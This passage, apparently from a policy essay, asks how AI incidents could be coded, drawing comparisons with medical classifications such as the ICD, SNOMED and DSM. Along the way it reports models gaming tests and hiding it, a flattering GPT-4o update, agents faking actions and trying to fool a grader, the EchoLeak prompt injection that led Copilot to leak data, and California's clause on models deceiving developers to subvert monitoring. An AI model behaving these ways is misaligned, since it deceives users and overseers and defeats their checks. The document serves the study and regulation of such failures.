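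Failure mode and detectability are not statistically independent, because a model that games its tests may also learn to hide it if training penalises open cheating. Their definitions are still separate, since "gaming a test" means the same thing whether or not anybody notices. The codes for a shortcut that somebody finds will be correct, but some shortcuts are never found and so never get a code. Their number can rise while the recorded total falls.

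Medicine has a similar problem with screening. A country that starts screening for a cancer will record more cases even if no more people have it, so statisticians need to know who was screened before they compare totals. The draft code's detection axis records who found an incident first, but not how many incidents everyone missed. Designers could add an extension for whether the model mentioned the failure in its reasoning, with a value for models whose reasoning nobody can read. If the share of incidents coded "not mentioned" rose, regulators would have reason to distrust a falling total.

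### The four conditions

SNOMED's history suggested four conditions for building comparable descriptions from parts. The axes of an AI incident code meet them to very different degrees:

| Condition | Harm, setting and system | Failure mode | Cause inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared lists | Available for setting; several compete for harm | Several compete | None |
| 2. Stable meaning | Yes | Yes, if the labels leave out causes | Unclear |
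| 3. Rules for combining | Easy to write | Easy for acts, hard for motives | Impossible to write without a list |
| 4. Clear definitions | Mostly | For acts, but not for motives | Rarely |

Organisations still have to agree on one list of harms and one list of failure modes, but no candidate list exists yet for causes inside the model.

A measure can easily lose its stable meaning by accident. Domingues and colleagues treat refusals in two ways. They keep a refusal to give dangerous instructions in the total because it is a good answer, but they leave out a refusal to answer a factual question because there is nothing to check. If a model gives 100 coherent responses, of which 50 are refusals and 10 are bad, its rate of bad responses will be 10% for dangerous content and 20% for hallucination. Both rules are sensible, but "rate" means something different in each, so the two figures can't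 be compared directly.

The draft code needs rules for combining its parts, but it has none yet. A coder could enter A1, a system that only gives information, together with F3, unauthorised access. That combination is as impossible as a fractured colon, because a system that only answers questions can't break into a computer. Near misses need a rule too. If a self-driving car nearly kills a pedestrian, one coder could choose the lowest severity because nobody was hurt, and another the highest because somebody almost died. Such rules are easy to write because they concern events that people can observe.

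**Clear definitions.** A coder can usually establish whether a system entered a computer without permission. It is much harder to establish whether the system meant to deceive someone, because that depends on what was going on inside the model. Doctors can often settle a similar question by looking at the body part involved, but AI has no agreed list of internal parts to check.

### Could interpretability research supply an anatomy?

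*Interpretability* is the study of how models work inside. Wang and colleagues used it to look for the parts responsible for emergent misalignment. Their main tool was a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components called features. They applied it to one layer in the middle of GPT-4o:

1. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after the harmful training, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most.
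2. They turned each of these up in the original model to see whether it began to misbehave, and turned the strongest ones down in the misaligned models to see whether they stopped.
3. They named the ten most influential features by reading the texts that activated them most.

The most influential feature was a "toxic persona", which was most active on the speech of morally questionable characters. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. It was also more active in the version of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on coding tests, although that model scored 0% on their main misalignment test.

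Different features produced different failures, which an anatomy of AI failures would require. Turning up the toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while turning up a "sarcasm/satire" feature did cause factual errors. A "deception" feature was the second most effective at making the model claim results from tools it didn't have. With a list of such features, a coder might be able to record where a false statement came from, much as a doctor records the site of an infection.

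*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides another hint of a common structure. It found that a model's internal activity on a test question, measured before any harmful training, could help predict how well aligned its answer would be after that training.

But there are good reasons to doubt that these findings amount to an anatomy. None of the misaligned models had a pattern of misbehaviour that matched any one feature. The features also come from GPT-4o, so Google couldn't use "feature 10" to describe a failure in Gemini, whereas a doctor can look for the femur in any patient.

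The same part may not even explain the same failure within one model. Earlier work by Soligo and colleagues found a "misalignment direction", a pattern of internal activity that looked much the same whichever harmful training data they used. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tested this on a wider range of data. Removing a misaligned model's own direction reduced its misbehaviour, but removing that direction from a copy trained on insecure code made the copy's misbehaviour worse. It is as if the same symptom came from a different organ depending on how the patient fell ill. *An Emergent Mirage* likewise found that changes inside the model didn't reliably coincide with changes in its behaviour.

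Researchers also disagree about what the parts should be. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who argues for individual neurons. When Cammarata examined the model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of its neurons seemed to have one main function, and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Africa calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is correct, neurons may be too small a unit for incident reports. Doctors report a broken hip rather than a list of damaged cells. Somebody would still have to group a model's neurons into larger parts that other models share.

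In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suggests that the current vocabulary for model behaviour may be holding back alignment research. He proposes a unit called the "cognitive pattern", a computation inside the model that certain contexts can activate and that influences what the model does. This would fit well with research on how training spreads traits, because training can make a pattern more or less influential. But a pattern known only by its effects can't independently explain them, so coders would need a way to recognise it before a failure, or in a model that hadn't failed.

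Interpretability research can't yet supply a usable list of internal causes, though it may in future. Designers of a coding scheme could prepare by reserving an axis for these causes and letting coders enter "unspecified" until someone publishes such a list.

### What works without an anatomy

The strongest reply to the objection is that much of an incident code doesn't need an anatomy. The ICD-11 code for the broken hip takes the fall, the rug and the home from lists of events, objects and places. These lists don't depend on the structure of the body, and the coder can choose from them without knowing why the bone was weak.

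Harm, setting and system are facts of this kind. A coder can establish that a customer lost money, that the company was an airline, and which product gave the answer. The lists for all three still need work, but they largely meet the conditions. A regulator could use them to compare companies even if nobody agreed on why models fail.

The system axis needs more precision than a product name provides. In Domingues and colleagues' experiment, the same 13 training sets produced average shifts ranging from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. A model also keeps its name when a customer fine-tunes it, although its behaviour may change completely. If an incident involves a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.3-70B, the code should identify the copy, or readers may blame every product built on that model.

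Failure modes can meet the conditions too if their definitions describe acts. An outsider with the logs can check whether an AI system "entered a computer without permission", "gave false information" or "altered a record". The draft code already allows more than one failure mode per incident. In the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI and METR disagreed about what the agents were looking for, but not about whose servers they had entered.

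The objection remains strong for failure modes that depend on a model's knowledge or goals, such as deception and sabotage. These are among the failures that worry AI safety researchers most, so leaving them out would be a serious loss. A coder could record the act as the failure mode and the suspected motive on the axis for causes, with a letter marking the motive as an inference. A search for false statements would then find every reported case, including cases where the developer and its critics disagreed about whether the statement was deceptive.

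## Do AI failure modes last long enough to keep a code?

Defining failure modes as acts helps coders agree on how to code this year's incidents. Regulators will also want to compare these incidents with those from 2030, and by then developers will probably have replaced every model in use today. The comparison will work only if the codes keep their meaning when the models change.

### Three kinds of change

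A failure can disappear or change when a developer replaces a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days. In the training run that Google described in October 2026, later versions of the model still took shortcuts but mentioned a smaller share of them in their reasoning.

New kinds of failure also appear. Li and colleagues listed the failure modes they found in a 2025 study of generative AI incidents. None obviously fits the July 2026 break-in, which OpenAI calls the first known attack of its kind.

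Words change their meaning too. Researchers who studied automatic summaries used to apply "hallucination" to anything the source text didn't support, even if it was true. In a September 2025 paper on why language models hallucinate, OpenAI used the word for plausible but false statements. A summary that adds a correct date missing from the original contains a hallucination in the older sense but not in the newer one. Legal terms can also shift, as "safety incident" did between versions of New York's bill.

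The list needs new codes only when new kinds of failure appear. If a failure disappears, its code can stay, with a count of zero. ICD-10 still has a code for smallpox, decades after its eradication, so doctors could report the disease if it came back. A code for excessive flattery would likewise let people track whether the problem returned after a later update. If a term changes meaning, its code can keep the old definition under a clearer name.

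### "Other" or constant revision

Sidhu and colleagues ask how to choose categories that stay meaningful as the technology changes. If categories are tied to one technology, most incidents soon fall under "other", as in their example of a list from before the transformer. But if maintainers keep revising the list, nobody can compare totals from different years.

A regulator using a fixed list of codes might learn that incidents had doubled but not which kinds had. Changing the list every few months would let the regulator see which kinds were common now, but not whether they were becoming more common.

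The danger of "other" is smaller for lists of acts. "Entered a computer without permission" made sense before transformers existed and will probably still make sense when they are no longer used. GMF's labels for methods, which include "transformer neural network", are more likely to become outdated. Even a list of acts will need additions, so its maintainers need a way to revise it while keeping past records usable.

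### How the ICD changes

The US used nine revisions of the ICD between 1900 and 1998 and kept each for 9 to 20 years, according to *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001). The tenth revision, which the US adopted for deaths from 1999, had about 8,000 categories for causes of death, up from about 5,000 in the ninth.

Some of the changes added detail. A heart attack had one code in ICD-9 and six in ICD-10. Others moved a condition, such as the transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply), from diseases of the circulation to diseases of the nervous system. A few changed the basis for grouping cases. ICD-9 grouped transport accidents by the type of vehicle, while ICD-10 groups them by who was hurt, such as a pedestrian or a cyclist.

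WHO updates ICD-11 more often but limits what each update can change. CIHI's *Learn more about ICD-11 with additional resources*, from the Canadian Institute for Health Information, summarises the schedule:

- Every year WHO publishes a release that leaves the structure of the four- and five-character codes alone.
- Every five years a release can change that structure.
- Every ten years WHO can change the rules for coding deaths and illnesses.

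An annual release can still add many codes. The 2024 release added more than 200 for allergens, according to Dublin Core, an organisation that works on standards for describing data.

### Codes for emergencies

ICD-10 has a block of codes, U00 to U49, that WHO can provisionally assign to new diseases so that coders don't have to wait for the next release. Many of these codes are still empty. The NHS's *Chapter XXII Codes for special purposes* lists entries with titles such as "Emergency use of U06.0" and explains that they are included so that every electronic system already has the code when WHO tells coders to start using it.

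WHO declared the new coronavirus an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and its classification committee met the next day. WHO then assigned the code U07.1, with the title "2019-nCoV acute respiratory disease". After naming the disease COVID-19 on 11 February, WHO changed the title but kept the code.

Health agencies may not start using a new code as soon as it exists. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first planned to adopt U07.1 in its next regular update, eight months after the emergency began (*New ICD-10-CM code for the 2019 Novel Coronavirus (COVID-19), October 1, 2020*, 2020). In March it brought the date forward to 1 April and described this off-cycle update as "unprecedented" (*New ICD-10-CM code for the 2019 Novel Coronavirus (COVID-19), April 1, 2020*, 2020).

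Changing provisional codes can make records harder to compare and search. U07.1 now covers only laboratory-confirmed cases, and U07.2 covers those diagnosed without a conclusive test. The original title made no such distinction, so the earliest totals may not be strictly comparable with later ones. Zika had the emergency code U06.9 until 1 January 2019, when WHO moved it to a permanent one, A92.5, according to WHO's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems 10th Revision*. A search for all Zika cases therefore has to include both codes.

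An AI incident coding system could reserve some unassigned codes for new failure modes in the same way. In July 2026, its maintainers could have told coders to use one of them for agents that coordinate without permission, and decided later where that failure mode belonged in the classification. Without a reserved code, coders would have had to choose "other specified", which would have mixed these incidents with all the others that fit no existing category.

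### Retiring a concept without deleting it

SNOMED CT changes more often than ICD. Since 2022 SNOMED International has published it monthly instead of every six months (*SNOMED CT July 2022 International Edition*, 2022). Old records still make sense after these changes because the maintainers never delete a concept or reuse its number. To retire a concept, they mark it inactive and, where possible, link it to a replacement.

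Ceusters, Spackman and Smith, in *Would SNOMED CT benefit from Realism-Based Ontology Evolution?*, counted the inactive concepts in the January 2007 release. There were 64,838, or 17% of the total, and the release gave these reasons:

| Reason | Concepts | Share of inactive concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate of another concept | 40,018 | 61.7% |
| Ambiguous | 14,694 | 22.7% |
| No reason given | 6,832 | 10.5% |
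| No longer a valid clinical concept | 1,199 | 1.8% |
| Moved elsewhere | 1,091 | 1.7% |
| Contained a mistake | 1,004 | 1.5% |

Most of these concepts are inactive because of editing problems, either duplication or unclear meaning, and very few because medicine changed. In an extreme case, the editors retired a concept for a capsule of the HIV drug saquinavir three times between 2003 and 2005 and revived it twice, as they changed their minds about whether it duplicated another entry. Neither the drug nor anyone's understanding of it had changed. A new AI list would probably need many corrections of this kind even if AI didn't change.

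Links to replacements make some of the corrections easy to follow. If a retired concept is the "same as" an active one, software can update old records automatically. If the retired concept was ambiguous, it is linked to several concepts that it "may be", and a person has to go back to the record. For example, in *Enriching a primary health care version of ICD-10 using SNOMED CT mapping*, researchers followed such links from "Type I diabetes mellitus with complication" to an active replacement, but made new matches by hand where the replacement didn't suit.

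Ceusters and colleagues' main complaint is that the releases don't record why a concept is new. A disease may be new, or it may be old and newly discovered. If a code for AI models tampering with records first appeared in 2027 and coders used it 50 times that year, readers would need to know whether models had just started to tamper or people had just started to check. The maintainers could record the reason for each addition in a sentence.

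### When the rules for combining codes change

Even when code numbers are permanent, a description that combines several codes can become outdated, because the rules for combining them can change. One team had translated 2,002 concepts from an older system into SNOMED CT, and 1,570 of the translations combined codes in this way (postcoordination). The team compared SNOMED CT's editorial guidelines from January 2005 and July 2006. Changes to categories or approved attributes over those 18 months had affected 1,118 of the 1,570 translations (71%).

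SNOMED CT was young then, but its structure still changes. *Real-World Use of Controlled Terminologies, Ontologies, and Vocabularies for Evidence Generation* reports that changes to the hierarchy alter the sets of concepts that researchers use to select patients. The same search may therefore return different patients on different versions of SNOMED CT.

The draft AI code could have the same problem, because it consists entirely of parts. Its maintainers could break old strings by changing what the slash means or which failure mode comes first, even if they kept every value on every axis.

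### Cimino's requirements

Much of SNOMED CT's policy follows requirements that Cimino set out in 1998 in *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century*. Several of the twelve requirements deal with change over time.

The most important is *concept permanence*, which means that a concept's name may change but its meaning may not. Cimino's example of a safe change is renaming "pacemaker" to "implantable pacemaker" when the vocabulary adds another type. An unsafe one is renaming "non-A-non-B hepatitis" to "hepatitis C". Doctors used the older diagnosis before they could test for hepatitis C, and many of those patients probably had it, but nobody can be sure that a particular patient from 1980 did. The old concept therefore has to stay as it is, even if no doctor uses it again.

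"Hallucination" is a similar case. If an incident database had used it as a code in 2023, its maintainers couldn't now rename the code "false or misleading output", because some of the old incidents might involve unsupported statements that were true. They would have to retire the code and create a new one.

The draft code breaks a different requirement, that an identifier should carry no meaning. The code F2 marks "gaming a test" as a failure mode, so maintainers couldn't move it to the axis for causes without changing the code. Single digits would also run out after nine or ten values. Cimino would give each value a permanent, meaningless number and show "F2" only as a label. ICD's codes have the same weakness, which is why transient ischaemic attack got a new code when it moved to another chapter.

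Cimino also rejects "not elsewhere classified" categories, because their meaning changes over time. In the draft code for the July 2026 break-in, FY covers the attempts to falsify records. If tampering got its own code in 2027, FY would cover fewer kinds of failure, though it would still be defined as "other specified". ICD-11 keeps such categories anyway. If an AI code does the same, users will have to remember that a fall in "other" after a revision doesn't mean unusual incidents have become rarer.

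### Linking the old count to the new one

Even careful revisions break some totals. Statisticians repair them by *bridge coding*, in which they code the same cases under the old and new editions and compare the counts. When the US moved to ICD-10, Anderson and colleagues did this with 1,852,671 death certificates from 1996, about 80% of that year's deaths. For each cause they calculated a *comparability ratio*:

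ratio = deaths under ICD-10 / deaths under ICD-9

A ratio of 1 means the new edition leaves the total unchanged. For influenza and pneumonia the ratio was 0.6982, so ICD-10 assigned about 30% fewer deaths to them. The main reason was a rule change. When a certificate lists pneumonia and a disease that could have led to it, ICD-10 is more likely to count that disease as the underlying cause.

The ratio then corrects the trend:

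1. Under ICD-9, the US recorded 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998.
2. Under ICD-10, it recorded 63,686 in 1999, an apparent fall of 30.7%.
3. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio gives 91,871 × 0.6982 = 64,144, the estimated total if coders had already been using ICD-10.
4. The fall from 64,144 to 63,686 is only 0.7%.

Almost all of the apparent improvement came from the new edition.

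Now take some made-up AI incidents. Suppose that the first edition of a code counts each incident under the failure mode closest to the harm, as the draft code does, and that the second edition, from 2028, counts it under the failure that happened earliest. The maintainers code 400 incidents from 2027 both ways:

| Failure mode counted | First edition | Second edition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading output | 210 | 210 | 1.00 |
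| Unauthorised access | 120 | 78 | 0.65 |
| Failed isolation | 40 | 64 | 1.60 |
| Gaming a test | 30 | 48 | 1.60 |

Suppose also that the published totals for unauthorised access are 100 in 2026, 120 in 2027 and, under the new edition, 96 in 2028. The double coding gives 78 for 2027, and applying the ratio to the 2026 figure gives 65. The comparable series is therefore 65, 78, 96, so unauthorised access rose by 23% in 2028, although the published totals show a 20% fall.

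### Where the bridge is weak

A ratio links totals, not individual cases, so the 0.65 in the example can't be used to identify which 42 incidents left "unauthorised access". If equal numbers of deaths leave and enter a category, its ratio is still 1. *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* used about 2.3 million bridge-coded deaths to estimate how well the two editions' categories matched. Sensitivity, roughly the share of deaths that stayed in the matching category, ranged from 26% to 100% depending on the cause.

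Small categories give unreliable ratios. In Anderson and colleagues' sample, deaths from syphilis fell from 33 to 21, a ratio of 0.64 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.40 to 0.87. Many kinds of AI incident would have counts about that size.

Ratios also go out of date. The ratio for Alzheimer's disease was 1.55, mostly because ICD-9 had put "Alzheimer's-type dementia" under a different heading. Over the next three years the editions didn't change, but doctors wrote such phrases on certificates more and more often. Anderson and colleagues estimate that this raised the ratio to at least 1.69 by 1998 and perhaps as high as 1.9 by 1999. In AI, incidents and vocabulary both change faster, so a ratio might be misleading within months.

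### Does medicine's method work at AI's speed?

Medicine had time to do all this. A team of specialists took seven years to implement ICD-10 for US death statistics, and an AI developer might release dozens of models in that time.

But a new model doesn't by itself require a new list. The influenza virus also changes from year to year, and its code stayed comparable through the move to ICD-10, with a ratio of 1.0088. Pneumonia's ratio was 0.6957 because of a coding rule, not a change in the disease. If a new model breaks into a computer, coders can record the incident under the failure mode they used for the old model and enter the new model on the system axis. Fast AI development is a problem mainly when it produces new kinds of failure, and emergency codes can cover those until the next release of the list.

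The lack of old records is a more serious difference. US states keep death certificates, which follow a common format, and software could recode about 80% of them. AI companies, by contrast, hold most of the evidence about their incidents. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of AI agents may not keep enough information for an investigator to trace what happened, and that logging users' data raises privacy concerns. Even where logs exist, outsiders may see only part of them, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI.

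Recoding doesn't need the full logs, however. A death certificate has only a few lines about the cause, and those were enough for recoding. If every AI incident code came with a short standard account of what the system did, in what order and to whom, people could recode most incidents from that. They would be unable to only when a new category depended on a fact that nobody had recorded, such as whether the failure was mentioned in the model's reasoning.

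The account would also have to stay up to date. Anderson and colleagues left out about 40,000 certificates because the electronic files still contained a provisional or incorrect cause, although officials had corrected the final statistics. A database would have the same problem if it kept only the first version of OpenAI's account of the break-in, which the company later added to.

The safest way to link two editions is for coders to apply both to each new incident during the last few months of the old one, while the people involved still remember the incident and the logs still exist. This would double the work for that period, and a rare failure mode might not occur often enough to give a usable ratio. It would not help with incidents from before the first edition, which are often known only from news reports.

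### Which axes would need frequent revision

The dilemma affects some axes much more than others:

| Axis | Likely revisions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, severity, detection, certainty | Rare | Injury, lost money and disputed evidence don't depend on the type of model |
| Setting | When the UN revises its industry codes | The maintainers can borrow the list and any official conversion tables |
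| Source, autonomy | Every few years | New arrangements appear, such as large groups of agents |
| Failure mode | Yearly, with emergency codes in between | New abilities make new acts possible |
| System and version | Continual, but only additions | Every release needs an entry, and old entries never change |
| Cause inside the model | Unpredictable | There is no agreed list yet, and research could overturn an early one |

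The system axis would grow fastest but cause the least trouble, because adding a new model's name doesn't change what the existing names mean. A regulator could compare harms by industry over ten years even if the list of failure modes had changed every year.

The counting rules need more protection from change than any of the lists. If the maintainers changed which failure mode comes first, or where one incident ends and the next begins, they could shift the totals for every kind of incident at once. WHO keeps its coding rules fixed for ten years at a time. Ten years may be too long for AI, but a change to these rules should always come with a period of double coding.

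## Can a failure be coded when its cause is unknown?

For most AI incidents, a coder would have nothing reliable to enter on the axis for causes, because the people who write the reports don't know why the system failed. This is a more basic problem than having to revise the axis often.

### Facts that nobody can get

The AI Incident Database relies on news stories, lawsuits and other public documents. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain that some facts (the design of a company's model, for example) are unavailable to its editors, meaning that somebody else has them, and others are unattainable, meaning that nobody can recover them.

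Compulsory reporting would give regulators some of the unavailable facts, but it would not supply the unattainable ones. A fact can be unattainable because a customer altered the system after buying it, or because the logs omitted the relevant part or were destroyed. Paeth and colleagues add that causation can also be unattainable, because it depends on whether the harm would have happened if the AI system had behaved differently.

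Even developers may be unsure what caused a failure. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update that flattered users, its best explanation was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the flattery together. A coder who had to pick one of those changes as the cause would record something OpenAI never claimed.

### Marking a guess as a guess

The GMF taxonomy handles uncertain causes with two markers, "known" and "potential". Pittaras and McGregor define "known" as nearly certain and "potential" as having above-average certainty. The annotator also links the label to a passage in the news report and writes down the reasoning, so a later editor with better evidence can upgrade or downgrade the label.

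In the first 41 incidents, expert annotators assigned an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 technologies and 3.78 technical causes per incident. That makes about 304 labels, of which 48.7% were "known". Goals are nearly always known, which raises this figure. If all 49 or so goals were known, only about 99 of the 255 technology and cause labels (39%) were.

An average of nearly four causes could mean that most incidents have several causes, or that annotators were listing rival explanations. The word "potential" covers both cases, so anyone who adds up the potential causes may count alternatives as if they had all happened. The draft code's letters are slightly more informative because they distinguish a party's statement (p), the coder's inference (i) and a dispute (d). The code would still need a rule for showing that two causes are alternatives.

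### What an investigator would need

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, group the possible causes of an agent's failure and list the evidence for each group:

| Group | Examples | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, the software around the model | Those instructions, technical documents, records of changes |
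| Contextual factors | An unclear task, a faulty tool, a web page with hidden instructions | The user's requests, what the agent read, records from its tools |
| Cognitive errors | Overlooking something, misunderstanding it, choosing badly, carrying out a plan badly | The model's written reasoning, its answers and actions |

One of their examples is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an attacker could email hidden instructions that got Copilot to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

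The contextual factor is the malicious email. The system factor is partly known. The software around the model failed to filter out the attacker's instructions, but its design isn't public. The cognitive error is unknown. Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Public information fits both explanations, which could require different repairs.

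Copilot's written reasoning might settle the question, but Ezell and colleagues warn that such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer. They also stress that a "cognitive error" is a flaw in what the agent does and doesn't imply a human-like mental state.

The evidence can also be missing. In 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if they violated its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some customers to store nothing by default. If a passenger argued with an airline for months, as Jake Moffatt did, the log of the chatbot conversation might no longer exist.

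### Leaving the cause for later

The European Commission's draft template lets companies wait until their final report to give the definitive cause. Before then, it includes open questions about the cause. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions like these may produce uninformative answers unless they come with enough guidance or a formal investigation follows.

Waiting to code the cause is sensible when the evidence takes months to collect, but it distorts recent totals. Suppose companies usually take six months to establish why a system failed. In a chart of causes, most incidents from the last six months will be coded as unknown, so every known cause will seem to be getting rarer. Analysts can avoid this by comparing incidents at the same age, using only the causes known six months after each one.

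Intent is harder to settle, because a complete log of what a model did may not reveal what it was trying to do.

### California's deception clause

California's law makes intent a legal question. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, one kind of critical safety incident occurs when a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside of evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour. The final law, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, also requires that the model do this in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

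A coder would need different evidence for each part of the clause. The July 2026 break-in shows how hard some of it would be to get:

| Requirement | Evidence needed | The July 2026 break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | A false statement or record, and signs that the model had the correct information | METR found clear signs of faked actions, apparently small tests |
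| The aim of subverting controls or monitoring | Reasoning that plans this, or repeat runs in which the deception stops when there is nothing to hide | Agents tried to fool a grader, which might not count as a control |
| Not in an evaluation designed to elicit it | The purpose of the test | The test measured hacking ability, not deception |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | An expert judgement of what could have followed | Open to argument |

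The second requirement is the hardest. Suppose a model deletes a log that its developer uses for monitoring. If its reasoning mentions only a full disk, the deletion was probably housekeeping. If it mentions avoiding detection, the clause may apply. If it mentions neither, nobody can tell the model's aim without further tests. "Deleted a record" would be the right failure mode in all three cases, because the act is the same.

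The developer holds most of this evidence, and has little reason to look for an aim if finding one would oblige it to file a report. Outsiders will have trouble checking its decisions. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), California's annual report on critical safety incidents will contain anonymised and aggregated information, so readers won't be able to recode individual cases.

### How often doctors leave out the details

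When a fact is missing, medical coders usually use a residual category. In *Coding Diagnoses from the Electronic Death Certificate*, Stausberg and Vogel (2024) applied ICD-11 to 433 different diagnosis texts from 200 German death certificates. Of the 494 stem codes they used, 226 (45.7%) were "unspecified" codes, such as 6D8Z for dementia with an unknown or unspecified cause. They needed at least one such code for 191 of the 200 certificates. Another 54 stem codes (10.9%) were for conditions with no precise category of their own.

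Only 31.3% of the ICD-10 codes on the same certificates were unspecified. The comparison is rough, because the ICD-10 figure counts repeated diagnoses and the ICD-11 figure doesn't. But ICD-11 does require details that the doctors hadn't written down. For 83 of the texts, the first code needed a second one for the underlying condition, which 77 of those texts didn't mention.

The 77 texts accounted for 212 entries. In 117 of these (55%), Stausberg and Vogel found that the doctor had recorded a causing condition in another entry on the same certificate. More than half of the gaps therefore came from the layout of the form rather than from doctors not knowing the cause. The certificates came from one health authority and one expert coded them, so the percentages may differ elsewhere.

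An AI incident code with fifty possible causes would probably produce more "unspecified" answers than one with five, even if coders used the same reports. It should also divide "unspecified" by reason, which ICD-11's Z codes generally don't do:

- *Not yet investigated*, as when Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose models were responsible.
- *Investigated but not established*, as with GPT-4o's flattery.
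- *Not disclosed*, for a company that may know the answer but hasn't published it.

Many "not disclosed" answers would give a regulator a reason to demand documents, while many "not established" answers would give it a reason to fund research.

### Psychiatry's five axes

Psychiatrists have no laboratory test for the cause of most disorders. The first two editions of the DSM treated many disorders as reactions to social stimuli. The third, DSM-III (1980), mostly avoided theories of cause and defined disorders by signs and symptoms that a clinician could observe or a patient could report.

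DSM-III also introduced five axes, which psychiatrists used with some changes until DSM-5 in 2013:

| Axis | What it held |
|---|---|
| I | Clinical syndromes, such as depression |
| II | Personality disorders and some developmental conditions |
| III | Physical illnesses |
| IV | Social and environmental problems, such as losing a job |
| V | Overall functioning, later a single score out of 100 |

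The first two axes were separate so that clinicians would consider how a patient's personality affected an illness. *Psychometric Properties of the Millon Clinical Multiaxial Inventory–III* gives the example of depression, which differs between narcissistic and dependent personalities. Narcissists usually become depressed when they can't avoid evidence of their own failure.

DSM-5 merged the first three axes into one list because the division didn't reflect a fundamental difference between the conditions. Clinicians can still note social problems and disability separately. DSM-5 also dropped the score out of 100, because it mixed symptoms, suicide risk and disability, and its reliability in everyday practice was doubtful.

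An AI code should avoid both faults by having each axis record one distinct kind of information. Axes I and II both recorded which disorder the patient had, splitting the disorders between two lists. Axis V, like the OECD's severity scale, combined several kinds of information.

*An insider's view of the new diagnostic and statistical manual* describes a broad campaign against DSM-5 by Allen Frances, who had led DSM-IV. The insider had the impression that Frances and others, including Robert Spitzer, who had led DSM-III, resented being excluded from the project. This is one side's account, and the campaign was against the manual as a whole rather than the loss of the axes.

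*M-CARE* defends the use of axes, at least for AI. It assesses a model on four of them: its trained tendencies, its instructions, how well the two fit together, and its situation. It argues that AI diagnosis is at an earlier stage than psychiatry, and that a fixed set of questions keeps people from simplifying too soon.

### Signs don't guarantee agreement

Defining disorders by signs and symptoms didn't make psychiatrists agree on diagnoses. In the DSM-5 field trials, repeated assessments of the same patients for major depressive disorder had a kappa of only 0.28, according to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*.

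Agreement on the same disorder was much higher with a structured interview. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, 60 people took a computer-assisted interview twice. Kappa was 0.77 for major depressive disorder, 0.76 for specific phobias and 0.71 for generalised anxiety disorder, but only 0.29 for social anxiety disorder. The two studies used different patients and methods, so the interview may not explain all of the difference for depression. Still, the result fits the medical coding trials, where people also agreed more when they used structured forms.

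Psychiatric diagnoses also overlap, which doctors call *comorbidity*. *The role of identity in the DSM-5 classification of personality disorders* reports that people with one personality disorder are at high risk of meeting the criteria for others. The most common personality disorder diagnosis was "personality disorder not otherwise specified".

One diagnosis can also cover very different patients. Borderline personality disorder requires at least five of nine criteria, which can be met in 256 different combinations. Two patients with the diagnosis may have only one criterion in common. An AI failure mode defined by a checklist would have the same weakness, so each mode should describe a single act.

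### Dimensions instead of categories

Some psychiatrists would rather rate patients on scales than assign them to categories. *The new ICD-11 diagnosis of personality disorder in forensic psychiatry* cites a meta-analysis which concluded that personality disorders are the extremes of a continuum that includes normal personality. The paper also reports that 95% of ICD-10 diagnoses of personality disorder fell into three categories. ICD-11 has replaced most of the ICD-10 categories with a single diagnosis graded by severity.

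DSM-5 contains both approaches. Its main section kept the ten old categories of personality disorder after political controversy within American psychiatry. *Wherefrom and Whither PD?* describes the alternative model in a later section, which has 25 traits in five groups. A diagnosis under this model requires at least moderate impairment and at least one trait in the pathological range. The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), a research project, applies a similar idea to mental disorders in general. It groups symptoms that tend to occur together into increasingly broad dimensions.

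Scales would suit AI models better than AI incidents. Harmful training can make many kinds of misbehaviour more common at once, and a set of scores could describe a model changed in this way. An incident report describes a particular event, such as a break-in, and regulators need categories to count such events.

### AI failures as mental disorders

*Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) lists 32 AI "dysfunctions" modelled on psychiatric diagnoses. They range from "Synthetic Confabulation" (hallucination) to "Übermenschal Ascendancy", in which an AI discards human constraints as obsolete. The taxonomy groups them into seven "axes", but a coder looks for the one best diagnosis across all seven rather than coding each axis separately.

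In a pilot study, 12 people read 20 short descriptions of real incidents and chose a diagnosis for each. On average they chose the most common answer 83.8% of the time, and two self-described experts had a kappa of 0.70. This is encouraging, but the task was much easier than real coding:

- Participants chose from three diagnoses rather than 32. Even if all 12 had guessed at random, they would have matched the most common answer about 48% of the time, because each person's choice helps to decide which answer is the most common.
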